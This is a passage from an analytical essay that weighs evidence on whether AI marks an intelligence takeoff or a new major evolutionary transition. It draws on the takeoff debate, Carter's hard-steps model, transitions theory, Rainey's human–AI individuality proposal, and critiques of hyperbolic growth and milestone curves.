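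If Hanson is right, the moon landings are evidence of what billions of people can do with shared knowledge, and only weak evidence of what a better brain can do. Machines that learn from human writing already have much of that knowledge, so they can't repeat the gain that humans got from starting to accumulate it.

Yudkowsky anticipates this reply. He accepts that humans may have crossed a threshold, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over it, rather than 10% or 0.03%. People forget things, explain them badly and can't copy a whole skill to someone else, as machines might. In the arithmetic above, if each generation passed on 99% of its knowledge instead of 90%, the total would be ten times as large.

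He also considers the objection that going from no sharing to 1% could matter more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand individuals who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, and better sharing might then add relatively little. He replies that the printing press arrived long after speech and writing but seemed to bring larger returns than either. This example is suggestive at best, since England had no measurable productivity growth until more than a century after printing arrived.

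The AI researcher Paul Christiano raises a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Chimpanzees are mostly selected for things other than technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it isn't surprising if some simple changes would make them much better at all three. These abilities may have risen abruptly in humans because selection had hardly favoured them before. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they should find the simple improvements early, and progress should be steadier than it was between apes and humans.

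Christiano's argument depends on how good people are at spotting simple improvements. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thinks it likely that evolution had simple changes within reach, and says the real question is whether humans will miss such changes in AI. The main difference, in the commenter's view, is that evolution favoured whatever raised fitness immediately, which culture did not do, while people aim for usefulness. But developers also tend to pursue what raises a score now, and they too could miss a change that helps only in combination with others. Christiano's argument makes a sudden leap in AI less likely but doesn't rule it out.

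The accounts have different implications for premise 3, that machines could soon learn most of what humans have not. If human success came mainly from better brains, a better-designed machine could go well beyond human knowledge, perhaps by itself. If it came mainly from culture, a single brilliant machine would soon exhaust what others had already discovered. To go further, it would need many collaborators, good ways of sharing results, and time to run experiments. Intelligence could turn sharply upward in either case, but an upturn that depended on culture would be harder to predict from the design of one machine.

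### Does a late arrival mean that intelligence is hard to evolve?

Intelligence capable of science took nearly the whole history of life to appear, which suggests that it is hard to evolve. But a selection effect complicates this inference, because any observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter based an argument on this effect, and Mills and colleagues set out his argument in detail. Carter compared the roughly 5 billion years humans took to appear with the roughly 10 billion years the Sun burns steadily. He then asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet had unlimited time.

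If the average time for observers to evolve is much shorter than 10 billion years, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger, unless something delayed them, and Carter could think of nothing that would have. An average close to 5 billion years would be a strange coincidence, since the speed of evolution and the life of a star have no obvious connection. The remaining possibility is an average much longer than 10 billion years. Most planets like Earth would then never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so before their star changed too much, often late in the time available.

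Carter explained the long average by "hard steps", developments that intelligence requires and that would each usually take longer than the time available. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Hardly anyone succeeds, and those who do will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if one lock is ten times as hard as another, because only people who were quick with every lock finish in time.

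The more hard steps there are, the later success tends to come. With n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. A planet is therefore half as likely to succeed in the first half of its time as in the whole of it if there is one step, and 1/32 as likely if there are five. On average, a successful planet completes its last step after n/(n + 1) of its time has passed, which is 50% for one step, 67% for two, 75% for three and 80% for four.

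Humans arrived about halfway through the Sun's steady life, so Carter settled on one or two steps. In later models of the Earth, the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before carbon dioxide runs short or the heat becomes too great. On the calendar used above, that would be between the end of March and late June of the following year. With this shorter window, humans arrived 70% to 80% of the way through, which fits slightly more steps.

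The steps researchers most often propose are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. (Biologists' list of major evolutionary transitions can't be used instead because it does not trace the path to humans.) Each step seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 840 million years. The longest gaps are only two to three times as long as the shortest. The model predicts roughly this pattern.

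Only the last step matters for premise 2. Yudkowsky argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to be a hard step, and the lock-picking arithmetic supports him. If five hard steps fell at random in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given gap lasted less than 5 million years is only about 0.5%. The chance that it lasted less than 50 million years, roughly the time since human ancestors had minds like those of mice, is about 4%.

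The popular list puts *Homo sapiens* last because it begins with the first animals, more than half a billion years ago. A hard step could lie somewhere in that longer period, for example between the nervous systems of the first animals and the brain of an early mammal. The late arrival of humans would then be evidence that something on the way to intelligence was hard, but not that the final stretch was.

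Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the history of Earth's environment, doubt that there were any hard steps. They offer two other explanations for the facts that seem to support the hard-steps model, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

First, some evolutionary steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one line of descendants dying out. Plants and algae, for example, gained photosynthesis when an ancestor took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar within the past 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over half a million species of land plants. If those three had died out early in Earth's history, nobody would know they had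 existed.

Other steps may have happened only once because the first success prevented a second. Any new life today would have to compete with well-adapted microbes, and the oxygen that living things put into the air probably makes it impossible for life to start again. The same could be true of human intelligence. Tool use, problem solving and an understanding of where others are looking all occur in other animals. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins or other primates before one lineage took over.

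They even raise the possibility that an industrial civilisation existed within the past 540 million years and left traces that geologists might miss or mistake for something natural. This is a warning about the evidence, not a reason to believe one existed. Premise 1 relies on the absence of signs that anything accumulated knowledge earlier, and the geological record preserves such signs poorly.

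The second explanation is that humans appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them, a delay that Carter couldn't think of. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live in the long term. Fires in the open need about 88%. Oxygen did not reliably reach such levels until 420 to 400 million years ago, so for about 91% of Earth's history neither humans nor an industry based on burning fuel was possible.

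Oxygen explains the delay only up to late November on the calendar. Another five weeks, or 400 million years, passed before *Homo sapiens*, and the air would have been suitable for much of that time. Mills and colleagues list other changes that might have mattered, such as nutrients, temperature and the movement of continents, but they don't show that any of them held back intelligence in particular. They argue that oxygen more or less had to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. Its rise could instead have been an unlikely event, and they allow that the hard steps might turn out to be geological rather than biological.

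Telescopes may eventually help decide this. If many Earth-like planets have oxygen-rich air, neither photosynthesis nor the build-up of oxygen was a hard step. If signs of life are common but oxygen is rare, one of the two probably was. Neither result would show directly how often animals become intelligent.

For now, the late arrival of human intelligence is weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and even weaker evidence that intelligent machines will be hard to build. Evolution almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, because the half-finished versions are useless, while people make wheels easily. Complex cells and many-celled bodies each took about a billion years to evolve, but Yudkowsky notes that engineers seem to have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts.

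## Whether AI belongs in the series of major evolutionary transitions

Cumulative culture let knowledge spread independently of genes. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed this change as one of eight major transitions in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. The eight span about 3.5 billion years, so a ninth would be a rare event. Whether AI could be the ninth depends partly on the definition of a major transition, which many biologists have narrowed since 1995.

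### The original list

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why some lines of descent became more complex, given that natural selection doesn't guarantee it. They proposed that complexity rose through a few changes in how living things store and transmit information:

1. Replicating molecules came together inside compartments.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had served as both gene and enzyme.
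4. Simple cells gave rise to complex cells with a nucleus.
5. Asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies in which some members don't breed.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

Language meets this information criterion because it lets people pass on what they have learned without waiting for genes to change. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, says such systems usually start with "limited heredity" and later reach "unlimited heredity". A system with limited heredity can pass on only a few types of message, as a set of ten alarm calls can give only ten warnings. In unlimited heredity, the possible messages vastly outnumber the individuals that could ever carry them. For example, a vocabulary of a thousand words gives 10³⁰ different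 strings of ten words, and although most are nonsense, no population could use up the rest.

### The narrower definition

Many entries on the list also involve units that once reproduced by themselves but afterwards could reproduce only as parts of something larger. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live outside the cell.

Language doesn't fit this pattern. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* points out that the genetic code and language both changed how information travels, but neither changed the unit on which natural selection acts. The 1995 list therefore mixes events with different causes. Mills and colleagues report that biologists have since moved towards a single criterion, the appearance of a new population of evolutionary individuals.

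*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives this individuality criterion two conditions. The members must depend on each other so completely that none can reproduce outside the group. They must also have so little conflict that the group behaves like one organism with one set of interests. An animal's body meets both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but they fail the first condition because their queens can still breed if the soldiers are removed. *Melipona* bees depend on each other but have too much conflict to meet the second.

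West and colleagues, who leave language out of their analysis, argue that humans meet neither condition. Szathmáry agrees that human groups aren't individuals in the way that beehives are, because their membership changes too quickly. But he includes language in his analysis, arguing that it allowed unrelated people to negotiate who does what, and that groups with successful customs grew or were imitated while others declined. In his view, most of the evolution that matters in humans is now cultural.

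According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the question, Andersson and Czárán go further and treat a closed group of humans and its distinct culture as a primitive organism, which they date to more than half a million years ago.

Current AI fails the individuality criterion more clearly than human societies do. People can have children without AI, so they don't depend on it in the required sense. AI systems do depend on people, but they didn't lose the ability to reproduce independently, because they never had it. The interests of AI systems, or of the companies that run them, can also differ from those of their users. For example, an app that earns money from attention may profit from keeping someone awake.

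This failure only slightly weakens the argument about a turning point in intelligence. The individuality criterion explains why living things are nested, with genes inside cells and cells inside bodies. A new individual need not have any knowledge that its parts lacked, and knowledge can grow quickly without any new individual, as it has since the invention of writing. The information criterion is more relevant to a claim about the growth of knowledge, but calling AI the next major transition on that basis relies on a definition that many specialists have abandoned.

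### Know-how that people can copy

The case that AI meets the information criterion comes from the physicist Xiao-Liang Qi, whose *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) divides the history of information on Earth into three transformations. When life emerged, DNA and RNA preserved useful traits after an organism died. Human language then let people pass experience directly to one another, and culture began to change much faster than genes. With AI, the most complex information processing no longer happens only in human brains.

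Qi considers what he calls know-how most important, meaning the part of a skill that people rarely write down. A scientific paper gives a method and a result but usually leaves out the failed attempts and practical tricks. A student has to work beside an experienced researcher for years to learn whether a strange reading is a discovery or a loose cable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and from their users. Qi argues that they pick up some of this know-how and that copies of a model can then spread it widely.

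If he is right, AI reduces the loss of knowledge between generations, which has always limited culture. A small rise in the share that each generation hands down can multiply the total that accumulates, and know-how is probably a large part of what gets lost. Programmers could copy software exactly long before language models, but they first had to spell out what it should do. A language model contains skills that nobody spelled out, and people can copy them just as exactly.

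Qi's argument is weak on where the know-how comes from. He complains that researchers never record much of what they know, but models learn mainly from records. He therefore wants AI systems to work with real instruments and software, where they would encounter failed trials and unexpected behaviour themselves. Because his third transformation depends on AI systems gaining this experience, it is partly a forecast.

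He also says that AI needs continuous learning and a diversity of ideas to make original discoveries. People keep learning as they use a language, and they differ from one another. A model whose learned connections stay fixed after training passes on only what it learned in training, and a million copies of it have the same blind spots.

Qi's series also leaves out writing. He argues that earlier information technologies improved the storage, transmission and retrieval of information but left its interpretation to people. That distinction is fair, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry didn't draw it. Writing, printing and the telegraph all clearly meet their information criterion as worded, because they changed how humans store and transmit information. AI meets it too, but so many inventions do that meeting it can't show that AI is exceptional.

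### New kinds of brain

Another extension applies the framework to the structure of minds. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* argues for broadening it to include every kind of biological unit, not only new evolutionary individuals. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) had already done something similar for nervous systems in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*.

They object to counting impressive abilities, such as imagination or language, as transitions. Such lists tend to favour whatever makes humans look special. They also struggle to explain how an ability arose if its main benefits came much later, since evolution can't plan ahead. Barron and colleagues count only changes in a brain's computational architecture, which is roughly how information flows through it and what memory it has for directing that flow. A change is a major transition if it widens the range of abilities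 that descendants can evolve. They propose five architectures:

- Decentralised: a hydra has a net of nerves and no brain. Sensors control nearby muscles, and simple learning is possible, such as getting used to a harmless touch.
- Centralised: a flatworm has a cluster of nerve cells in its head that combines the senses and commands the whole body.
- Recurrent: an insect's brain feeds results back into earlier stages. Signals can therefore linger, and the insect can connect events that happen at different times.
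- Laminated: vertebrates and cephalopods have several loops that run in parallel and influence one another. This lets an animal model the consequences of an action in detail before it acts.
- Reflective: humans can represent the flow of their own thinking and change it, so they can learn better ways of approaching a problem as well as better answers.

According to Barron and colleagues, the original advantage of recurrence was probably efficiency. A recurrent network can send a signal through the same cells several times, while a one-way network would need more layers, which use energy. The first animals with recurrent brains may have done only what their ancestors did, using less energy, and the new abilities came later in their descendants. Such a transition might pass unnoticed when it happens. By the same reasoning, an impressive test score is no evidence that one has occurred.

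Current AI systems look more like a new combination of these architectures than a sixth one. Barron and colleagues note that ordinary stored-program computers already have reflection, because a program can alter its own instructions, although programmers seldom use this ability. A typical language model sends text through its layers in one direction, adds the result to its input and starts again, which creates a loop. A model that writes a plan and then revises it does something close to reflection. But most models don't change their own learned connections while they work; developers do that between versions.

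A better argument for a sixth architecture, which Barron and colleagues don't make, is that a copy of a language model starts with everything the original learned, while no animal is born with the connections its mother's brain formed through experience. Developers can then train the copy further or redesign the system around it. This plausibly widens what later systems can become, which is the right kind of evidence, but the argument stretches "evolvable" to cover whatever engineers can build next. Barron and colleagues could also look back over hundreds of millions of years to see what each kind of brain made possible, and nobody can do that for AI yet.

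### Humans and AI as a single individual

AI could also take part in a major transition without becoming an evolutionary individual. In 2025, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argued that intelligence grows by symbiosis, with simpler systems joining to form larger and more capable ones. If he is right, people and AI might be the next systems to join.

Symbiosis alone is too common to mark a major transition, though. Peas and beans get nitrogen from bacteria in their roots, and West and colleagues leave this partnership off their list because the plants can grow without the bacteria and because some bacteria cheat. Similarly, people who rely on AI at work may be much better off with it, but they can still live and reproduce without it.

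The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has worked out what more it would take. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks it almost impossible that human societies will turn into something like beehives, which would require a small breeding caste. He considers a merger between people and their AI devices much more likely. Natural selection can act on such pairs only if three things are true:

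- Pairs differ from one another.
- The differences affect how many children the human partners have.
- Children's pairs resemble their parents' pairs.

Rainey thinks the last condition is easy to arrange. AI devices don't reproduce, but a parent could copy the contents of a device onto a new one for each child, and a law or custom could make everyone do this. Selection would then favour pairs of person and device that work well together, people would come to depend on their devices, and eventually the law or custom would be unnecessary. Information might pass from only one parent, as mitochondria do, because inheritance from both could create conflict between the two versions.

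An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can start this process. Rainey's colleagues put two strains that differed only in colour, red and green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities, moved two samples of about a hundred cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain took over. But when they chose the most evenly mixed communities, which looked yellow, the mix was still there after 35 rounds. Selection on the groups had overcome the green strain's advantage, even though the two strains had no history of cooperation. Rainey predicts that in a longer experiment the strains would evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves.

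The 35 rounds took 70 days. At 25 years per generation, 35 human generations would take 875 years. Over that time, companies would probably replace their AI systems hundreds of times, so it is hard to see what the inherited partner would be.

In the between-species mergers that West and colleagues accept as major transitions, the partner usually passes from parent to offspring. This condition is hard for AI to meet even over one generation. When a few companies supply the same models to millions of people, a child's AI resembles a stranger's almost as much as it resembles the parent's, even though, as Rainey points out, children often get a parent's old phone, or at least the family's apps and subscriptions. A personal AI that learned one family's habits over decades would meet the condition much better than current chatbots do.

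Rainey argues that AI differs from tools such as hammers because it learns from a particular person and responds immediately, so the person and the AI can each adapt to the other. He is answering the objection that people have long depended on tools without anyone expecting to merge with them. He accepts that hammers affect human survival and that their design evolves with use.

He and the ecologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 opinion article, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises. They compare the possible merger of humans and AI with the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI.

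The comparison with microbes is imperfect because both microbes could reproduce before they merged, whereas AI cannot. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains how Rainey's more recent work addresses this difference. He now argues that a line of descent can produce a new component from within itself and later absorb it into a larger individual, so AI would not need a history of reproducing independently. The same announcement on the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's website repeats that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation.

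Szathmáry gives three signs that a population is on its way to a major transition: units that once reproduced separately are joining together, they achieve more together than apart, and something about inheritance is new. People and AI arguably show the last two. Even if they showed all three, we still wouldn't know how important the event was, because Szathmáry also recognises "limited" transitions, in which a new unit forms but its descendants don't diversify much. He says the two kinds of transition can be distinguished only after time has passed.

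A human–AI individual would not necessarily be a new mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats whether it is one as a separate question that depends on how the combined system is organised. Aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria inside them, for example, can't live without each other, but nobody supposes that they form a single mind.

### AI as a cultural technology

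In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and markets. On this view, a language model is a new way for people to use what others have found out, and is no more a new kind of intelligent being than a library is. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap, for example, gets a condensed version of advice that plumbers and householders wrote down.

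The comparison with markets is a good reply to Qi, who thinks AI is special because machines now process complex information that only brains could process before. A market price combines what thousands of buyers and sellers know about their needs and costs, and no single person has all that information or combines it. If that counts as complex processing, it was happening outside individual brains long before computers existed. Qi could answer that a market does only one kind of processing, whereas a language model can discuss almost any subject. The disagreement would then be about breadth, which is a matter of degree and doesn't point to a sharp break.

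On the cultural view, AI could still be important. The number of books grew much faster after the invention of printing, and AI could similarly increase the use of knowledge. It would then belong in the history of human inventions, where it has several predecessors.

This view accounts better for what models learn from than for what they could do afterwards, since a student also begins with what others have written and may later discover something new. David Silver's company hopes to build a superlearner that would learn from its own experience instead of human text, and such a machine would be hard to describe as a way of passing on human culture.

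### What would decide the question

An obvious test of whether AI belongs in the series is whether AI systems reproduce, vary and accumulate knowledge without people. Some of these three requirements are more informative than others.

Reproduction is the least helpful criterion. Anyone with the file and enough computers can copy a model, but people decide which models to run, retire or develop further. Evolution can still happen under such control, as it has with maize, which can't spread its seeds without farmers but has changed enormously under their care. If AI systems form a line of descent, they are at present more like a crop than a wild species. Their need for people therefore doesn't show that they are mere tools, although it does mean that selection depends on human preferences.

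Variation in AI is more informative if researchers also ask whether it comes from engineers or from the AI systems themselves. When engineers think of every change, the improvement of AI is part of human culture. When the systems propose changes, test them and keep the ones that work, a growing share of the search for improvements happens outside human heads. Most real cases will lie between the two, so researchers would have to estimate how much of the search the systems do instead of answering yes or no.

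Accumulation bears most directly on whether AI begins a new stage in the growth of knowledge. Researchers could test for it by giving a group of AI systems computers, instruments and a store of human knowledge, then adding no further human text or guidance. Each generation of systems would learn from what the previous one recorded. If the group's knowledge levelled off near what people had given it, the cultural view would be right about those systems. If it kept growing for many generations, with results that outsiders could check, AI would have become a second source of cumulative culture.

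Qi suggests a milestone that is easier to observe, which is an AI system contributing to a research project at a level comparable to a graduate student co-author. He says AI systems are already beginning to offer new hypotheses and unexpected connections. But graduate students work in a human research culture, where other people give them problems and correct their mistakes, and an AI system could reach this milestone with the same support. Reaching it would show that AI can contribute to a cumulative culture, but not that it can sustain one.

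The table scores AI as people use it in 2026. Language is the only one of the three on the 1995 list.

| Criterion | Language | Writing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes how information is stored and passed on | Yes | Yes | Yes, including some know-how |
| Units that once reproduced alone can now do so only together | No | No | No |
| So little conflict that the group acts as one organism | No | No | No |
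| New cognitive architecture that widens what can evolve | Possibly, as part of reflection | No | Undecided |
| Complex processing moves to a new carrier, as in Qi's series | Yes | No | Yes for Qi, doubtful on the cultural view |
| Accumulates knowledge without people | No | No | Not shown |

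## What long-run growth curves say about the present

Several researchers have tried to place the present on a long-run growth curve by plotting the dates of earlier turning points, and others have plotted world population or economic output. They all fit a simple formula to the past and extend it by a few decades. Some of the formulas rise to infinity, which seems to favour the upturn reading, while others level off, which favours the midpoint reading. Many formulas of both kinds have their critical date between 2000 and 2050.

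### A population formula that runs to infinity

In most species, members compete for food and space, so each one leaves fewer surviving offspring as numbers grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, follow a logistic curve. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that people might be different because they communicate and can join forces against nature. A larger population could then improve each member's living conditions, and the percentage growth rate would rise with numbers, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

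They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was N = 179 billion/τ^0.99, where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left before late 2026. Its typical error was about 7%. The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and each doubling on the way takes about half of the time that remains. (The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.)

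Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population of his time, and Napoleon to within 30, so the date seemed to be getting firmer. But their formula also puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They thought growth had to stop before the population became infinite, and proposed cutting the average family to just above two children.

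The formula failed long before its final date:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

Researchers disagree about when population stopped following the hyperbolic curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, puts the break in the early 1970s. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, puts it after 2000. But Yakovenko's own hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, more than two billion above the actual population. Growth rates also support the earlier date. Under von Foerster's formula, the rate should have risen from about 1.8% a year in 1970 to almost 4% in 2000, but it fell from about 2% to about 1.3%.

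Population stopped following the hyperbolic curve because people began to have fewer children. Korotayev points to the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Models of hyperbolic population growth usually assume a loop in which more people means more inventors, more inventors means better technology, and better technology supports more people. The last step stopped holding when families no longer used better technology to raise more children.

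Yakovenko, a physicist, argues more abstractly that hyperbolic growth had to break down because the time population needs to grow by a factor of 2.7 could not shrink much below a human lifetime. On a hyperbola that ends in 2030, that time was about 300 years in 1730, 200 in 1830 and 100 in 1930. He borrows the idea from physics, where a pattern that holds over many scales breaks down at the smallest one, as turbulence does where viscosity smooths it out. His argument gives a rough date for the break but doesn't explain why couples chose smaller families.

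He then replaces the infinity with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast is hard to believe. The world had 8.06 billion people in mid-2023 and was adding around 70 million a year. At that pace, it would reach his maximum by about the end of 2025. The decline would require a net loss of 75 million people a year, which is more than now die annually from all causes. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fitted a model to the recent period, in which growth slows as numbers rise, and project a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076.

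Yakovenko's account of the more distant past is more useful. He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, when its speed quadrupled and modern hyperbolic growth began. Von Foerster's single curve therefore leaves out this change. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. The two would also have risen together if population growth drove fuel use, and he thinks each drove the other.

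Population thus had an upturn around 1700 and has since passed an inflection point in the strict sense. Yakovenko's curve is steepest in about 2007, and the actual yearly increase peaked earlier, around 1990. This supports the midpoint reading for population but is much weaker evidence about knowledge, which can keep growing when population doesn't.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

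A second group of fits uses lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. Unlike the points on a population curve, these milestones were chosen for their importance.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made such lists famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he plotted the time from each milestone to the next. One of his charts uses 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, independently compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Modis and Panov used entirely different sources, and many of their entries differ. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them correspond.

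Korotayev turned the gaps into rates. If the next milestone came 100 years later, for example, the rate was one hundredth of a milestone a year. For the Modis–Kurzweil list he found:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.999). Panov's list gave almost the same result, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and 2027 in place of 2029. Both formulas are hyperbolic, although Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential.

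Korotayev argues that the pace of milestones has already begun to slow, although the formula's rate becomes infinite within a few years and so seems to support the upturn reading. World population followed a formula of the same form with nearly the same final year, and its growth began to slow around 1973, half a century before that year. If he is right, the final year would roughly mark an inflection point in the strict sense, where the pace of milestones stops rising and starts to fall.

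Seven years later, he and two colleagues used the same dates for a very different forecast. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world stands on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"), put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one because these years coincide with the end of the milestone curves. But the curves contain no information about how computers learn, so the coincidence can't justify near-certainty. Since the same date can be read as the start of either a slowdown or a fundamental change in human evolution, it gives little reason to prefer one reading over the other.

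The formula's implications for the recent past are easier to check. The expected number of milestones between two dates is 2.054 × ln[(2029 − start)/(2029 − end)]. From 2000 to the start of 2026, this is 2.054 × ln(29/3), or about 4.7. The list counts the Industrial Revolution as one milestone, so the formula implies about 4.7 changes of that size in those 26 years and another 2.3 in the next two.

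This count is somewhat too high, because Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of a gap. He mentions in a footnote that using the middle of each gap instead puts the constant for Panov's list nearer 1 than 2. If milestones had kept to the average spacing of the Modis–Kurzweil list, there would have been about three since 2000. Even three are hard to find. AI may turn out to be one and smartphones are a possible second, but most people would struggle to name a third that compares with steam power.

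### How a list can produce its own curve

The close fit may come from the way people make lists. If each milestone is half as old as the one before, at 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, then the gap after each milestone is half its age, and the rate is always 2 divided by the age. Any events with those dates, such as eclipses, would give the same formula.

The Modis–Kurzweil list comes close to this pattern. The table shows five of its entries, with ages counted back from 2029. The choice of year matters only for the recent entries.

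| Milestone | Age in years | Gap to the next | Age ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 2.0 |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 3.0 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,936 | 2,470 | 2.0 |
| Industrial Revolution | 254 | 125 | 2.0 |

The last column corresponds to the 2.054 in Korotayev's formula. It stays between 1.3 and 3.0 for the whole list.

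A very high R² is almost guaranteed for such a list of milestones. Each milestone must fall between the previous one and the present, so the gap between the two is always some fraction of the earlier one's age. Ages on the list range from ten billion years to a few decades, so widely that differences between the fractions barely affect the fit. Even if every gap were a random fraction of that age, between 20% and 90%, R² would still be about 0.99.

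Korotayev is impressed that two such different lists lead to the same formula. He says he had serious doubts about both, including many of their dates, until he saw how closely the results agreed. But if a law of nature governed when the great changes came, independent compilers should mostly have found the same changes. A habit shared by the compilers would explain why they chose different events with the same spacing. One such habit may be listing more events from recent times, for which, as Sandberg warns, records are fuller. Another is trying to cover billions of years in a couple of dozen entries without leaving out the last few centuries.

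If the gaps between events on a list shrink towards the compiler's own time, the list will also tend to converge on a date soon afterwards. The American historian Henry Adams made a calculation of this kind in 1909 and got 1921, although a second version gave 2025. Korotayev got 2027 from the list for which Panov's own method gave 2004. The choice of method moved the date by 23 years, which is almost as long as the period since 2000, in which the formula predicts several revolutions.

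Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, replies to a version of this objection based on the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people judge a change relative to what is already there. For example, a second candle is obvious next to one candle but not next to a hundred. If people perceive the past in this way, a recent century seems long and a century a million years ago seems negligible, so they would space older milestones further apart. Korotayev accepts that this bias can produce a hyperbolic list, but he argues that real acceleration is the main explanation for the two lists.

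Nobody picks population figures for being memorable, but their match with Panov's milestones doesn't show that the milestones were important. In his 2018 article, Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between neighbouring milestones on the human part of Panov's list. The gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. Any dates with that spacing would produce this match. On a hyperbola that ends in 2027, population is inversely proportional to the time left, so it grows 2.67 times whenever the time left shrinks 2.67 times.

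The population data are good evidence that human numbers grew faster and faster for a long time. But they don't confirm the milestones, and they can't support a law for the billions of years before humans. Neither list passes the test of being chosen in advance, because both compilers knew the whole of history when they chose their milestones. A fairer attempt would define a milestone first and then search every period equally hard, which is probably impossible for the early history of life.

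### Modis's logistic curves

Modis rejects the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from his list. In 2002 he forecast that the rate of change was about to stop accelerating and start to decline. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues more generally that all natural growth is logistic, so what looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. By his figures, the exponential is 15% above the S-curve when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, so a trend that has only just begun to bend visibly has a ceiling about seven times its current level.

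This argument assumes a ceiling but gives no way to locate it before the bend appears. Even a clear bend can mislead, as one of Modis's own examples shows. Cumulative US oil production fitted an exponential well until 1951 and an S-curve after that. An S-curve past its midpoint implies that annual production keeps falling, as it did for decades after 1970. Shale drilling then raised annual production to new records.

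His forecast for the internet went wrong faster. He mistook a pause in growth for saturation and put the ceiling at 72% of the US population, which he thought the country had already reached, and at around 67% in the European Union. He expected the rest of the world to reach 33% within ten years, though he allowed that poorer countries would eventually go much higher. More than 90% of Americans and more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online.

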